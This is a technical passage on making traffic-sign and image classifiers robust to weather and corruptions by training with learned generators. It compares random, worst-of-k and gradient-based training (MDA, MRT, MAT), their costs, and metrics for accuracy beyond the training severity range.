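The theorems also do not limit how bad the worst image in the set can be. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with an error function that has a single spike of height $a$ and width $2/a^2$. As $a$ grows, the maximum error rises without limit, but the average falls towards zero because the spike becomes so narrow. Random draws would rarely land on such a spike, but a search for the image with the highest loss might find it. Training on the worst case is therefore more exposed to unrealistic images than training on random draws.

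Wong and Kolter trained the generator on 600,000 CIFAR-10 images altered with 12 types of corruption, including blur, snow, frost and fog. For test images, the closest match they found in the learned set had an average mean squared error of 0.005, compared with 0.029 for random draws. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, an error of 0.005 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.07 per value. The set therefore contains close approximations of unfamiliar corrupted images. However, all the training and test images were at severity level 5, so the result only shows that the generator works on new photographs at a familiar severity.

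### Comparing the two kinds of generator

| | MUNIT with unpaired images | Conditional variational autoencoder with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Clear and varied images, which may show different scenes | The same scene with and without the variation |
| Theoretical support | An aim for the whole distribution of images | Error bounds for individual pairs |
| Main failure | The sign may change along with the weather | The ball may include unrealistic images |
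| Control over strength | Limits on each entry of $\delta$ | The radius $\epsilon$ |

Matched pairs of images are hard to obtain in real weather. ACDC pairs its street images with clear-weather photographs of the same places, but the traffic changes between the two visits, so a generator trained on these pairs might learn to move cars as well as add snow. Artificial corruptions provide exact pairs with no extra work. CURE-TSR contains clean and snowy versions of the same footage, so a developer could use either method on it.

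Where paired images exist, a few pairs per image may be enough. Wong and Kolter trained one generator to rotate, resize and shift handwritten digits. With a single altered copy of each digit, its approximation error was 0.10, about the same as the 0.11 with a fresh alteration at every step. But the pairs should include the clean image. On CIFAR-10, pairing two corrupted versions of the same photograph raised the first estimate of the error from 0.005 to 0.019, although a more thorough search for the closest match reduced the difference to 0.001.

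Unpaired images are easier to collect, but the two sets may differ in more than the weather. Suppose stop signs make up 10% of the clear photographs and 30% of the snowy ones. A generator whose outputs exactly matched the distribution of snowy photographs would have to turn some other signs into stop signs. MUNIT's adversarial loss encourages such changes, while its content loss discourages them. The developer can reduce this conflict by choosing sets with similar proportions of each sign, but this requires labels, or at least some knowledge of where the photographs come from.

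Each group describes the other's variations as simple. Wong and Kolter write that their pairs let them learn more targeted and complex changes, while Robey and colleagues claim to handle more challenging, natural shifts. Neither group compares the two generators on the same data, so there is little basis for choosing between the methods on accuracy alone.

### Generator quality and classifier accuracy

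Robey and colleagues tested how much the generator's quality matters. They trained MUNIT to turn low-contrast photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset into high-contrast ones, and saved a copy of the generator after 10, 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 training steps. With each copy, they ran five trials of a method that trains a classifier on the hardest of ten random settings, then tested the classifiers on real high-contrast photographs.

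Classifier accuracy rose as the generator's training progressed. After 10 steps the generator produced only noise, and the classifier trained with it did about as well as one with standard training, which reached 55.9% on this task. The noise seems to have done little harm, probably because the classifier also trained on the original images. In the main comparison on the same task, the method that trains on the hardest of ten settings reached 74.3%.

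The experiment supports checking the generator before training a classifier with it, for instance by looking at samples to see whether the digits are still recognizable. It does not test stronger variation, because the test photographs had the same high contrast as set $B$. "Quality" here means resemblance to set $B$, and a generator could reproduce light snow perfectly without producing heavy snow. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that there is no guarantee that a learned generator reflects natural conditions, and they leave open when it can be relied on.

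### Producing stronger variation than the generator has seen

Robey and colleagues hope that changing $\delta$ will turn light snow in an image into a blizzard, but the training objectives discourage this when all the examples are mild. If set $B$ contains only level 2 snow, a generator that meets its objective exactly will produce only level 2 snow. The real snow images used to train the discriminator are all level 2, so it can easily classify a level 4 image as generated, and the decoder learns to avoid such images. In a conditional variational autoencoder, the decoder's output becomes less accurate whenever it contains more snow than the paired image. Heavier snow can therefore come only from imperfect training or from values of $\delta$ outside those used in training.

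The choice of images for set $B$ also affects what $\delta$ can represent. In the CURE-TSR experiment, Robey and colleagues trained the generator to map level 0 to level 2. The snow setting was the same throughout set $B$, so severity varied little and $\delta$ could instead capture the position of the flakes or the colour of the scene. Putting levels 1 and 2 in set $B$ would give the generator examples of increasing snow without extending the training range.

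Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, measured how far a generator can depart from its training images. They used BigGAN, which learned from ImageNet photographs and turns a random latent vector $z$ into an image. For each edit, such as zooming in or raising the brightness, they looked for a direction $w$ in the space of latent vectors that had the same effect:

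$$w^* = \arg\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{z,\alpha}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(G(z + \alpha w),\; \mathrm{edit}(G(z), \alpha)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathrm{edit}$ is an ordinary image-editing operation, $\alpha$ is its strength and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between two images. After training, a larger $\alpha$ should give a stronger effect.

BigGAN usually puts the main object in the middle of the picture. By moving along the learned directions, Jahanian and colleagues could shift the object's most common position to anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 of the image's width or height. When they moved too far along a direction, some images stopped changing and others became unrealistic. For example, a Persian cat grew as they zoomed in, then stayed the same size however far they raised $\alpha$, while vertical shifts of more than 150 pixels produced unrealistic images. Curved paths through the latent space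 worked about as well as straight ones.

The available range depended on how varied the training images were. The same direction turned red sports cars blue but could not recolour fire engines, presumably because nearly all the fire engines in the training images were red. Jahanian and colleagues conclude that an attribute can shift in proportion to its variability in the training data, and that the generator cannot move entirely outside that data. This evidence is indirect, because BigGAN is a different network from MUNIT and moving an object is a different task from adding snow. If the same rule holds, though, a generator trained on a single level of snow should be able to increase it only very slightly.

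They also extended the range by adding edited images to the training set and training the generator and the direction together. This is feasible for zooming because a computer can enlarge any photograph. A developer who could edit realistic heavy snow into photographs would have less need for a learned generator, and the added images would bring heavy snow into the training range.

*GAN "Steerability" without optimization* (2020) notes that straight paths through a latent space can lead to regions of low probability, and that some methods follow curved paths to avoid them. Curved paths help keep the images realistic, but they are less suitable for extrapolation, because a generator trained only on light snow assigns a very low probability to a blizzard.

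### Latent radius as a measure of strength

The radius in Wong and Kolter's method looks like a more promising way to control strength. In their CIFAR-10 generator, each type of corruption lies within its own range of distances from the centre of the ball. A radius of 5 includes all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but excludes fog, frost, snow, glass blur and elastic distortion, so a developer can restrict training to some types of corruption by reducing the radius.

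However, this ordering compares types of corruption and gives little evidence about degrees of severity within a type. Every training image was at level 5, so the experiment does not show whether snow at level 2 would lie closer to the centre than snow at level 5. The benchmark also has no level 6 for checking images from beyond the chosen radius.

Wong and Kolter's lighting experiment comes closer to a graded scale. They used about a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions, and searched the learned set for lighting that would cause errors. At the full radius of 17, the search began to find images with dark shadows that hid the objects. A larger radius allowed harsher lighting, but the radius still came from the range of real examples.

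Extrapolation would be simple to test directly with artificial snow. A researcher could train the generator on pairs at levels 0 to 2, then measure how closely the learned set approximates each image at levels 3 to 5. Repeating this with a larger radius would show whether the extra settings add heavier snow or only distortions. The test would use the reserved images, so the researcher would have to run it after fixing every choice about the generator and classifier.

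### Scaling up a learned change

Another approach is to leave the settings within their training range and enlarge the change that the generator makes. Suppose that haze mixes an image $x$ with a uniform pale grey $g$ at opacity $a$, so that the hazy image is $x' = (1-a)x + ag$. Multiplying the change by a factor $s$ gives

$$x + s(x' - x) = (1 - sa)\,x + sa\,g$$

This is the same haze at opacity $sa$. With $s = 2.5$, a layer with 20% opacity becomes 50% opaque, like the grey layer at level 5 in CURE-TSR. For this simple kind of haze, an accurate generator of the mild form is enough to produce the severe form.

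The same calculation fails for snow because it makes the existing flakes more opaque but adds no new ones, so the sign stays visible between them. Applying a snow generator to its own output might add flakes. Robey and colleagues already chain generators to combine two types of variation, such as brightness and contrast. But the second pass would start from a snowy image, and the snow generator has learned to process only clear ones. Mild examples are thus more likely to suffice when the severe form is the same change at greater strength than when it contains something new.

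Diffusion models allow similar scaling inside the network. The generator that Dünkel and colleagues built for CNS-Bench multiplies a learned adjustment by up to 2.5 and adds the result to its weights. Adjustments for several changes can be added together. At high strengths the object sometimes disappears, much as BigGAN's images became unrealistic. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the adjustments may work more reliably for some object categories because those are more common in the underlying models' training data. This fits the finding that a generator's range depends on the variety of its examples. But the CNS-Bench generator had already learned heavy snow, so its output is weak evidence that a generator can extrapolate from light snow.

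A classifier may nevertheless cope with heavier snow than its generator can produce. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on CURE-TSR with generated variation at severity 2 or 5. On real level 5 images from the snow test set, two of their methods gained only two to three percentage points from the more severe training. With rain, one method did better after the milder training. If these results hold more widely, the generator does not have to produce heavy snow, as long as the classifier learns from light snow to rely on features of the sign that remain visible in heavy snow.

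## Training a classifier with the learned model

Once the generator $G$ has learned to add light snow, its weights stay fixed and only the classifier is trained. The objective is to train on the setting $\delta$ in the nuisance space $\Delta$ that raises the loss most on each image. Searching exhaustively for that setting is impractical, because trying even five values for each entry of an eight-entry $\delta$ would mean generating 390,625 images per photograph. Robey and colleagues instead use three procedures that require less computation. Model-based data augmentation (MDA) trains on random settings, model-based robust training (MRT) on whichever of several random settings gives the highest loss, and model-based adversarial training (MAT) on a setting found by following the gradient of the loss.

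### One training step

The classifier learns from small batches of labelled images, 64 at a time on CURE-TSR. Each training step has four parts:

1. Take a batch of clean images.
2. Choose settings for each image and generate altered copies of it.
3. Compute the loss on the altered copies, using the original labels, and add $\lambda$ times the loss on the clean images.
4. Change the classifier's weights to reduce the total.

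With one altered copy, an image contributes

$$\ell(G(x,\delta),\, y;\, w) + \lambda\, \ell(x, y; w)$$

The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and Robey and colleagues set it to 1. They need the clean term because their generator turns every clear image into a snowy one. With $\lambda = 0$, the classifier would train only on snowy images and might become less accurate in clear weather.

The procedures differ in part 2, and $k$ means something different in each. In MDA, the program makes $k$ altered copies of each image, each with a randomly drawn setting, and the classifier trains on all of them. Robey and colleagues normally use $k = 3$. They add up the losses on the copies without averaging them, so a larger $k$ also reduces the relative influence of the clean image. With $\lambda = 1$, the clean image supplies one of four loss terms at $k = 3$ and one of 51 at $k = 50$.

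MRT draws $k$ random settings, normally 10, in the same way as MDA. It then computes the classifier's loss on each resulting image and keeps only the one with the highest loss. For any $k$, the training loss has two terms, one for that image and one for the clean image.

In MAT, $k$ is the number of search steps, also normally 10. The search starts at $\delta = 0$ and uses projected gradient ascent. The gradient $\nabla_\delta\, \ell$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each entry of $\delta$ increases. To compute it, the program works backwards from the loss to the pixels of the generated image, and then through $G$ from the pixels to the settings. It then updates $\delta$:

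$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\Delta\big(\delta + \alpha\, \nabla_\delta\, \ell(G(x,\delta),\, y;\, w)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. If a setting falls outside $\Delta$, the projection $\Pi_\Delta$ moves it to the nearest point in $\Delta$. For example, if each entry must lie between −1 and 1, an entry of 1.3 becomes 1.

Wong and Kolter use nearly the same search, but their permitted settings form a ball, so the projection shortens any vector that extends outside it. They also rescale the gradient to length 1, so every step is equally long however steep the loss is. On CIFAR-10 they take seven steps, each a fifth of the radius long, which is enough to reach the edge from the centre.

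### A worked example

Suppose that $\delta$ is a single number between −1 and 1, and that the classifier's loss on one image is

$$L(\delta) = 0.2 + 0.3\,\delta + 0.6\,\delta^2$$

The loss is lowest at $\delta = -0.25$ and rises towards both edges, to 0.5 at −1 and 1.1 at 1. Three random draws of −0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 give losses of 0.164, 0.500 and 0.704. MDA trains on all three images, whose average loss is 0.456, while MRT keeps only the image at 0.7, which has the highest loss.

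For MAT, the gradient is $0.3 + 1.2\,\delta$. With a step size of 0.5, the search goes as follows:

| Step | Gradient | New $\delta$ | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| 2 | 0.480 | 0.390 | 0.408 |
| 3 | 0.768 | 0.774 | 0.792 |
| 4 | 1.229 | 1.388, cut to 1 | 1.100 |

MAT reaches the true maximum in four steps, but the image it produces after one step is easier than the average random draw. MAT with a small $k$ and a small step size is therefore not a worst-case method.

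The result also depends on the starting point. From $\delta = -0.5$ the gradient is negative, and the search moves left to −1, where the loss is only 0.5. More steps would not help, because gradient ascent climbs towards a nearby peak, which may not be the highest one. In this case the three random draws would have found a harder image.

### Choosing the worst draw per batch or per image

The MRT pseudocode that Robey and colleagues published in 2020 runs $k$ rounds, each of which draws a setting for each image in the batch and adds up the losses. It then keeps all the settings from the round with the highest total, so it selects the worst round for the whole batch rather than the worst draw for each image.

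Suppose a batch has two images, with losses of 0.9 and 0.1 in round 1 and 0.2 and 0.6 in round 2. Round 1 has the higher total, so the classifier trains on the second image at a loss of 0.1, although its loss in round 2 was 0.6. Choosing the round separately for each image would have kept the losses of 0.9 and 0.6.

The problem grows with batch size, because hard and easy draws cancel out and every round has nearly the same average loss. For independent draws, the selected average exceeds a random one by an amount roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. Suppose all 64 images in a batch have the loss function from the worked example. Random settings then give an average loss of 0.40, and choosing the worst of ten draws for each image raises it to about 0.87. Choosing the worst of ten rounds for the whole batch raises it only to about 0.45, and even 50 rounds give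 only about 0.47.

At this batch size, MRT as printed is therefore close to random augmentation with one draw. The published results come from code that Robey and colleagues released separately, which may choose per image even though the pseudocode does not. Anyone repeating the experiments should check this and report which version they used.

Related methods choose a transformation for each image. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, train on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) also chooses per image, and ranks any transformation that causes a mistake above those that do not.

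The pseudocode for MAT also sums the loss over the batch, but this does not weaken the search. If the classifier processes each image separately, one image's setting does not affect another image's loss, so each setting follows the gradient of its own image's loss.

### Hybrids of random and gradient search

Starting gradient ascent from a better point can keep it from stopping at a low local maximum. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and Caceres (2024) introduced two hybrids for this purpose in *Towards Robustness to Natural Variations and Distribution Shift (Student Abstract)*. MDAT starts MAT's search from one random setting, while MRAT starts it from the worst of $k$ random settings and then takes $T$ gradient steps.

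In the worked example, a random start has a 37.5% chance of lying below −0.25, which would send MDAT to the wrong edge. MRAT with ten candidates for the image would go to the wrong edge only about 3% of the time. From the draw of 0.7, it reaches the maximum in one step. MAT happens to start on the right side here, but with a different loss function its fixed start could be on the wrong side every time.

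A harder image is not necessarily more useful for training, however. In the 2024 experiment, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained classifiers on dark photographs of house numbers from SVHN and tested them on much brighter ones. Average accuracy over five runs was 80.3% for MAT, 78.2% for MDAT and 76.9% for MRAT, which has the most thorough search of the three. In their later work on snow and rain, the hybrids performed about as well as MAT.

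The 2024 abstract also describes AugMix-RT, which keeps MRT's selection step but replaces the learned generator with AugMix's hand-written transformations. It reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for ordinary AugMix. Selecting the worst candidate barely changed accuracy on this task, although average calibration error fell from 7.8% to 5.8%.

### The effect of $k$

Robey and colleagues varied $k$ on the shift from low to high brightness in SVHN. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

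| Method | $k = 1$ | $k = 5$ | $k = 10$ | $k = 20$ | $k = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | 81.7 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 80.3 | 79.7 |
| MRT | 81.2 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| MAT | 81.9 | 75.6 | 75.7 | 79.9 | 76.3 |

From $k = 1$ to $k = 50$, accuracy falls by 5.6 points for MAT and 2.0 for MDA, and rises by 1.3 for MRT. At $k = 1$, MRT and MDA are the same method, since the worst of one draw is that draw, so the half-point difference between their results gives a rough idea of the noise. In the 2024 brightness experiment, which used a different test set, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 2.1 points for MDA, 0.4 for MRT and 0.2 for MAT. The decline for MDA could be chance. The decline for MAT is probably real, but it is not steady, since accuracy recovers to 79.9% at $k = 20$.

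Robey and colleagues suggest that more steps let MAT find more challenging variation. That explains why the training images get harder, but not why the classifier gets worse. Perhaps MAT concentrates on extreme settings that are rare among real bright photographs. For MDA, the shrinking weight of the clean image may contribute. The small gain for MRT is expected if the code selects whole batches, though selecting per image could also produce it.

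The same paper's main comparison gives much lower accuracies for what it describes as the same brightness shift: 70.9% for MRT, 69.5% for MDA and 52.2% for MAT. In the table above, MAT with ten steps scores 23.5 points higher. That gap is larger than any effect of $k$, so the two experiments must differ in some other way.

The generator in this task had already learned to produce high brightness, so even $\delta = 0$ should give a bright image, and a single step of MAT may be enough. For a blizzard, the classifier might benefit from the strongest snow the generator can make, and the best $k$ could be different. A developer can choose $k$ by holding out the highest level within the training range, as with other hyperparameters.

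### Training cost

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues compare the work per batch, which is constant for MDA, proportional to $k$ for MRT, proportional to the number of gradient steps $T$ for MAT and MDAT, and proportional to $k + T$ for MRAT. They set both $k$ and $T$ to 10.

Their MDA uses one random draw per image, while the original uses $k$. Their conclusion that MAT takes $T$ times as much computation as MDA applies only to the version with one draw. The following table gives the number of passes per image in each procedure, including training on the clean image. A forward pass computes an output, and a backward pass computes gradients.

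| Method | Generator passes (forward, backward) | Classifier passes (forward, backward) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| MDA, 1 draw | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |
| MDA, 3 draws | 3, 0 | 4, 4 |
| MDA, 10 draws | 10, 0 | 11, 11 |
| MRT, 10 draws | 11, 0 | 12, 2 |
| MAT or MDAT, 10 steps | 11, 10 | 12, 12 |
| MRAT, 10 draws and 10 steps | 21, 10 | 22, 12 |

With ten draws, MDA makes about as many generator passes as MRT and more backward passes through the classifier, so it no longer uses less compute than MRT.

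In measurements by Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, MAT took the longest to train, followed by MRT and then MDA, as expected. Pixel-wise adversarial training with ten gradient steps was faster than MDA with one draw. Their classifier has only four layers, so one pass through the generator probably took longer than ten gradient steps through the classifier. With a larger classifier, the generator would account for a smaller share of the training time.

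Engstrom and colleagues used rotations and shifts, which need no generator, but training on the worst of ten candidates still took about six times as long as standard training. The factor is below ten because the candidates need only forward passes.

Because random settings do not depend on the classifier's current weights, a developer can generate a pool of snowy images once and reuse it for MDA, or select the worst images from it for MRT. This saves most of the generator passes but uses more storage and gives less variety. MAT cannot use a fixed pool because its settings depend on the classifier at every step.

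On CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter needed 22 hours to train the generator and 28 hours for adversarial training of the classifier, both on one graphics card. For lighting changes, they needed 16 and 12 hours. None of these methods adds computation after training, because the classifier then runs without the generator.

### When to use gradients

MAT requires a differentiable generator, such as MUNIT or the conditional variational autoencoder. Commercial effects programs, like the one used to make CURE-TSR's snow, are generally not differentiable, but MDA and MRT can use them because they need only the output images. *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets* (2019) offers another option for such programs, evolutionary search. It also tests random search, which it describes as often a very strong baseline.

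Even where gradients are available, they may not lead to the worst setting. Engstrom and colleagues found that the loss has many separate peaks as an image rotates and shifts, and that gradient search could not reliably find the highest. Trying a grid of 775 combinations of rotation and shift worked far better. In pixel-wise attacks, they note, different peaks tend to have similar heights, so it matters less which one the search reaches. A learned $\delta$ with two or eight entries is much closer in size to the three numbers that describe a rotation and shift than to the thousands of pixel values in a photograph. This may be why Robey and colleagues generally got better results from random draws than from gradients.

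Wong and Kolter's results suggest that the choice between random draws and gradient search depends on what the classifier has to withstand. On ordinary corrupted CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 90.5% after training with random draws and 90.3% after training with gradient search. When an attack searched the learned set for the worst image within a radius of 10.2, accuracy was 43.4% after random draws and 55.6% after gradient search. The attack used the same kind of search as the gradient-search training, which may have favoured the classifier trained that way. The comparison on ordinary corrupted images is more relevant to snow, because snowflakes are not arranged to fool a particular classifier.

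For snow, MDA with one or a few draws is a sensible first choice. It takes little compute and lets the developer check whether the generator helps at all before running a search. MAT's extra compute is easier to justify if it clearly improves accuracy at the held-out training level. It may do so for some types of weather, since Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found that MAT had a significant advantage over MDA at the highest severity in rain but not in snow.

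### How large the nuisance space should be

*Optimizing Data Augmentation Policy Through Random Unidimensional Search* (2021) tested how the maximum strength of hand-written transformations affects accuracy. Raising the maximum, for instance from 30 to 90 degrees of rotation, always lowered accuracy when training used fixed strengths, but raised it when training drew the strength at random, because most draws were still mild. MAT is closer to the fixed case, since its gradient search often ends at the edge of $\Delta$. A larger $\Delta$ is therefore probably riskier for MAT than for MDA, which draws at random.

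However, training over a large space can work with gradient search. Wong and Kolter trained at the full radius of 28, although three quarters of the corrupted images had codes within 10.2 of the centre. Accuracy on clean images was still 94.6%, compared with 95.2% for standard training.

The box that Robey and colleagues use leaves out most of MUNIT's eight-entry style codes, and random draws from it tend to fall well away from its corners. The draws have a root-mean-square distance of 1.63 from the centre, compared with 2.83 for both MUNIT's own codes and the corners. So MDA trains mostly on styles that are closer to the centre than usual, while MAT can move to the corners. A developer who uses MDA can correct this by drawing from MUNIT's normal distribution instead, which stays within the region the generator was trained on.

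Before training, the developer can generate images at several distances to check whether larger distances add snow. The developer can then choose $\Delta$ by comparing accuracy at the held-out training level. A larger $\Delta$ that adds only distortion will probably not improve accuracy there.

### When a generated image no longer shows its label

All three procedures give the altered image the label of the original. That label is wrong if the generator has covered the sign completely or turned it into another sign, and the two failures have different effects.

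If the sign has disappeared, the image contains no information about the label, and the classifier can do no better than predict how common each class is. With 14 equally common classes, its average loss on such images cannot fall below $\ln 14$, about 2.64. Because training cannot remove this loss, MAT tends to keep choosing blank images, and much of the training uses examples from which the classifier can learn little. If the generator has instead turned the sign into a different one, the classifier learns a specific mistake that it may repeat on real signs.

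Searching for high loss makes both failures more frequent. If 2% of random settings spoil an image, then 2% of MDA's altered images are spoiled. If MRT chooses a candidate separately for each image, about 18% of images have at least one spoiled candidate among ten, and 64% have at least one among 50. The spoiled candidate will often have the highest loss, so MRT will tend to select it. Choosing whole batches, as in the printed pseudocode, largely avoids this because it hardly selects for hard images.

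Random samples from the generator can therefore look fine while MAT trains on bad images. A developer should inspect the images that the search selects at several points during training. If the images no longer show the sign, the developer can shrink $\Delta$, take fewer steps or switch to MDA. An automatic filter like the one in CNS-Bench is another option, but a filter that discards every image that a classifier gets wrong would also remove the difficult, valid images that the training needs.

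Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, try to prevent the problem in advance. They divide the generator's settings into a part $z_\parallel$ that determines the label and a part $z_\perp$ that does not, so that

$$\mathbb{P}(y \mid z_\parallel, z_\perp) = \mathbb{P}(y \mid z_\parallel)$$

The gradient search then changes only $z_\perp$. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that this division is rarely possible, because developers do not always know which variations should affect the label. Heavy snow is hard to assign to either part even in principle, because the amount of snow does not change which sign is there but does determine whether anyone can see it.

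They also combine the label part of one image with the other part of a different image, and avoid blending two settings because the result might fall outside the permitted set. A developer could do something similar with MUNIT by using only style codes extracted from real snowy photographs in training. This would probably reduce the number of spoiled images but also limit the generated snow to roughly the strengths in the photographs.

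## Measuring performance beyond the training range

Suppose a developer trains two traffic-sign classifiers, P and Q, on snow levels 0 to 2 and tests both at all six levels. This table gives invented figures for the percentage of test images that each classifier labels correctly.

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 99 | 98 | 97 | 80 | 62 | 46 |
| Q | 88 | 87 | 86 | 77 | 71 | 65 |

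Averaged over all six levels, P scores 80.3% and Q scores 79.0%. Over the reserved levels 3 to 5, Q averages 71.0% and P 62.7%. The overall mean hides P's steeper decline because half of the levels are within the training range, where P leads by 11 points. Reporting only the overall mean would make P look better, although Q performs better in snow heavier than any in training.

### Accuracy, drops and averages

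The basic measure is accuracy at each severity level, and most other measures summarize it. Accuracy at a single level can be misleading. For example, P is still three points ahead of Q at level 3, one step beyond the training range, and Q doesn't take the lead until level 4.

The drop in accuracy from a reference level measures how quickly a classifier deteriorates as severity increases. The highest training level is a better reference here than the usual level 0 because the drop then covers only the levels beyond the training range. From level 2 to level 5, P loses 51 points and Q loses 21. A drop can also be small because accuracy was already low at the reference level. For example, a classifier that labels every image a stop sign has no drop because its accuracy is the same at every level.

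The mean over the reserved levels summarizes performance beyond the range, but it counts each level equally, even if the steps between levels are uneven. It also does not predict accuracy in use, which depends on how often heavy snow occurs. P leads by 11 points within the range and trails by 8.3 beyond it. If levels are equally common within each group, Q therefore makes fewer errors overall only when more than about 57% of images come from beyond the range. A developer might still prefer Q below that share if errors in a blizzard are more dangerous.

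### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others, so a plain average over types depends heavily on which types a benchmark includes. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this in ImageNet-C by comparing each classifier with AlexNet, a deep network from 2012. Write $E^f_{s,c}$ for the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at level $s$. The corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

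The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of $\mathrm{CE}^f_c$ over all types of corruption. A value of 100% means that the classifier does as badly as AlexNet. The relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it compares how much the two networks deteriorate:

$$\mathrm{rCE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{0}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{0}\big)}$$

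To apply these formulas to P and Q, suppose the reference network's error rate is 10% at level 0 and 15%, 25%, 40%, 55% and 65% at levels 1 to 5.

| Measure (lower is better) | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption error, levels 1 to 5 | 117/200 = 58.5% | 114/200 = 57.0% |
| Relative corruption error, levels 1 to 5 | 112/150 = 74.7% | 54/150 = 36.0% |
| Corruption error, levels 3 to 5 only | 112/160 = 70.0% | 87/160 = 54.4% |

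The ordinary corruption error puts Q slightly ahead, although the overall mean favoured P, because the corruption error leaves out level 0. The relative version gives Q a much larger lead, partly because Q makes more mistakes on clean images and so has less accuracy to lose. Both standard formulas include levels 1 and 2, which are in the training range here. A test of performance beyond that range should sum over only the reserved levels.

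Dünkel and colleagues report relative corruption errors of 0.926 for a standard vision transformer and 0.790 for ResNet-152 on CNS-Bench, the benchmark of generated images with continuous severity. The transformer therefore loses nearly as much accuracy as AlexNet, but it remains much more accurate because AlexNet starts from a much lower level. The ratio also becomes unstable when a corruption barely affects AlexNet, because the denominator is then close to zero. Dünkel and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy at several severities instead of relying on one aggregate figure.

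### Failure points

Dünkel and colleagues also measure severity image by image. If $x_s$ is an image at severity $s$ and $y$ is its label, the failure point is the lowest severity at which the classifier gets the image wrong:

$$s^*(x) = \min\{\, s : f(x_s) \neq y \,\}$$

A histogram of failure points shows whether errors build up gradually or appear all at once. Suppose that P and Q never recover on an image once they have failed on it. Out of 100 images, P then has 3 failure points within the training range (levels 0 to 2) and 17, 18 and 16 at levels 3, 4 and 5. Q has 14 within the training range, then 9, 6 and 6. Of the images each classifier still labels correctly at level 2, P fails on 53% by level 5 and Q on 24%.

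Real classifiers sometimes misclassify an image at one severity and classify it correctly at a higher one. This may happen if a snowflake covers a digit at level 3 and the flakes fall elsewhere at level 4. The failure point records only the first error, so it can understate a classifier's accuracy at higher levels. Images that the classifier never misclassifies have no failure point within the scale, and averaging only the others would leave out the classifier's best results. Measuring the failure point also requires the same scene at every severity.

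### Robust accuracy over a latent radius

All these measures use a fixed set of test images. Robust accuracy instead replaces each image with the worst one in a stated set. For the learned sets of Wong and Kolter, in which the settings $u$ form a ball of radius $\epsilon$, it is

$$\mathrm{RA}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \; \min_{\lVert u \rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f\big(G(x_j,\, \mu(x_j) + \sigma(x_j)u)\big) = y_j\big]$$

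The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the classifier is right and 0 otherwise, so an image counts as correct only if no setting in the ball causes an error. Since it is impossible to try every setting, Wong and Kolter search with 50 gradient steps, each a twentieth of the radius long. This search can miss errors, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true accuracy.

Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without the radius at which it was measured. In their text, Wong and Kolter compare 66% robust accuracy after adversarial training, measured at radius 3.9, with 17.8% after training directly on the corrupted images. Their table shows that the 17.8% was measured at radius 10.2, and that training on the corrupted images gives 37.2% at radius 3.9. Adversarial training therefore leads by 29 points at radius 3.9, rather than 48.

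A test with a large radius can still fall within the training range. Wong and Kolter train at radius 28 and test at no more than 10.2, which is like training on snow up to level 5 and testing at level 2. Such a test measures how well a classifier resists a deliberate search among changes within its training range.

A test radius larger than 28 would not settle the matter either, since the extra settings might add only distortions. A given radius also has no fixed meaning across generators. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* that the spread $\sigma(x)$ rescales the ball for each image and each generator. Testing on real images from the reserved levels avoids both problems.

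### Certificates from randomized smoothing

An attack may find no error because its search was poor, whereas a certificate guarantees that no error exists anywhere in a stated set. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes certification, which returns a radius within which the label cannot change, from verification, which checks a property specified in advance. A complete verifier can also find a radius by testing one value after another. However, complete verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, a common piecewise-linear unit, so running time may grow very quickly with network size.

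Wong and Kolter certify their classifiers with randomized smoothing, which replaces a single prediction with a vote:

1. Draw 10,000 settings $u$ from a normal distribution centred on 0, with standard deviation $\tau$ in each entry.
2. Generate an altered image from each setting and classify it.
3. Take the most common label as the prediction, and compute a lower confidence bound $p$ on its share of the votes.
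4. If $p$ is above one half, the prediction is the same for every setting within the radius $R = \tau\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With $\tau = 3.19$, a bound of 0.90 gives a certified radius of 4.1, and a bound of 0.99 gives 7.4. If all 10,000 votes agree, the bound is 0.9993 and the radius is 10.2, the largest this noise level can certify. Wong and Kolter chose the noise level so that this radius could be certified, but no test image reached it. They certified 39.4% of images at a radius of 3.9.

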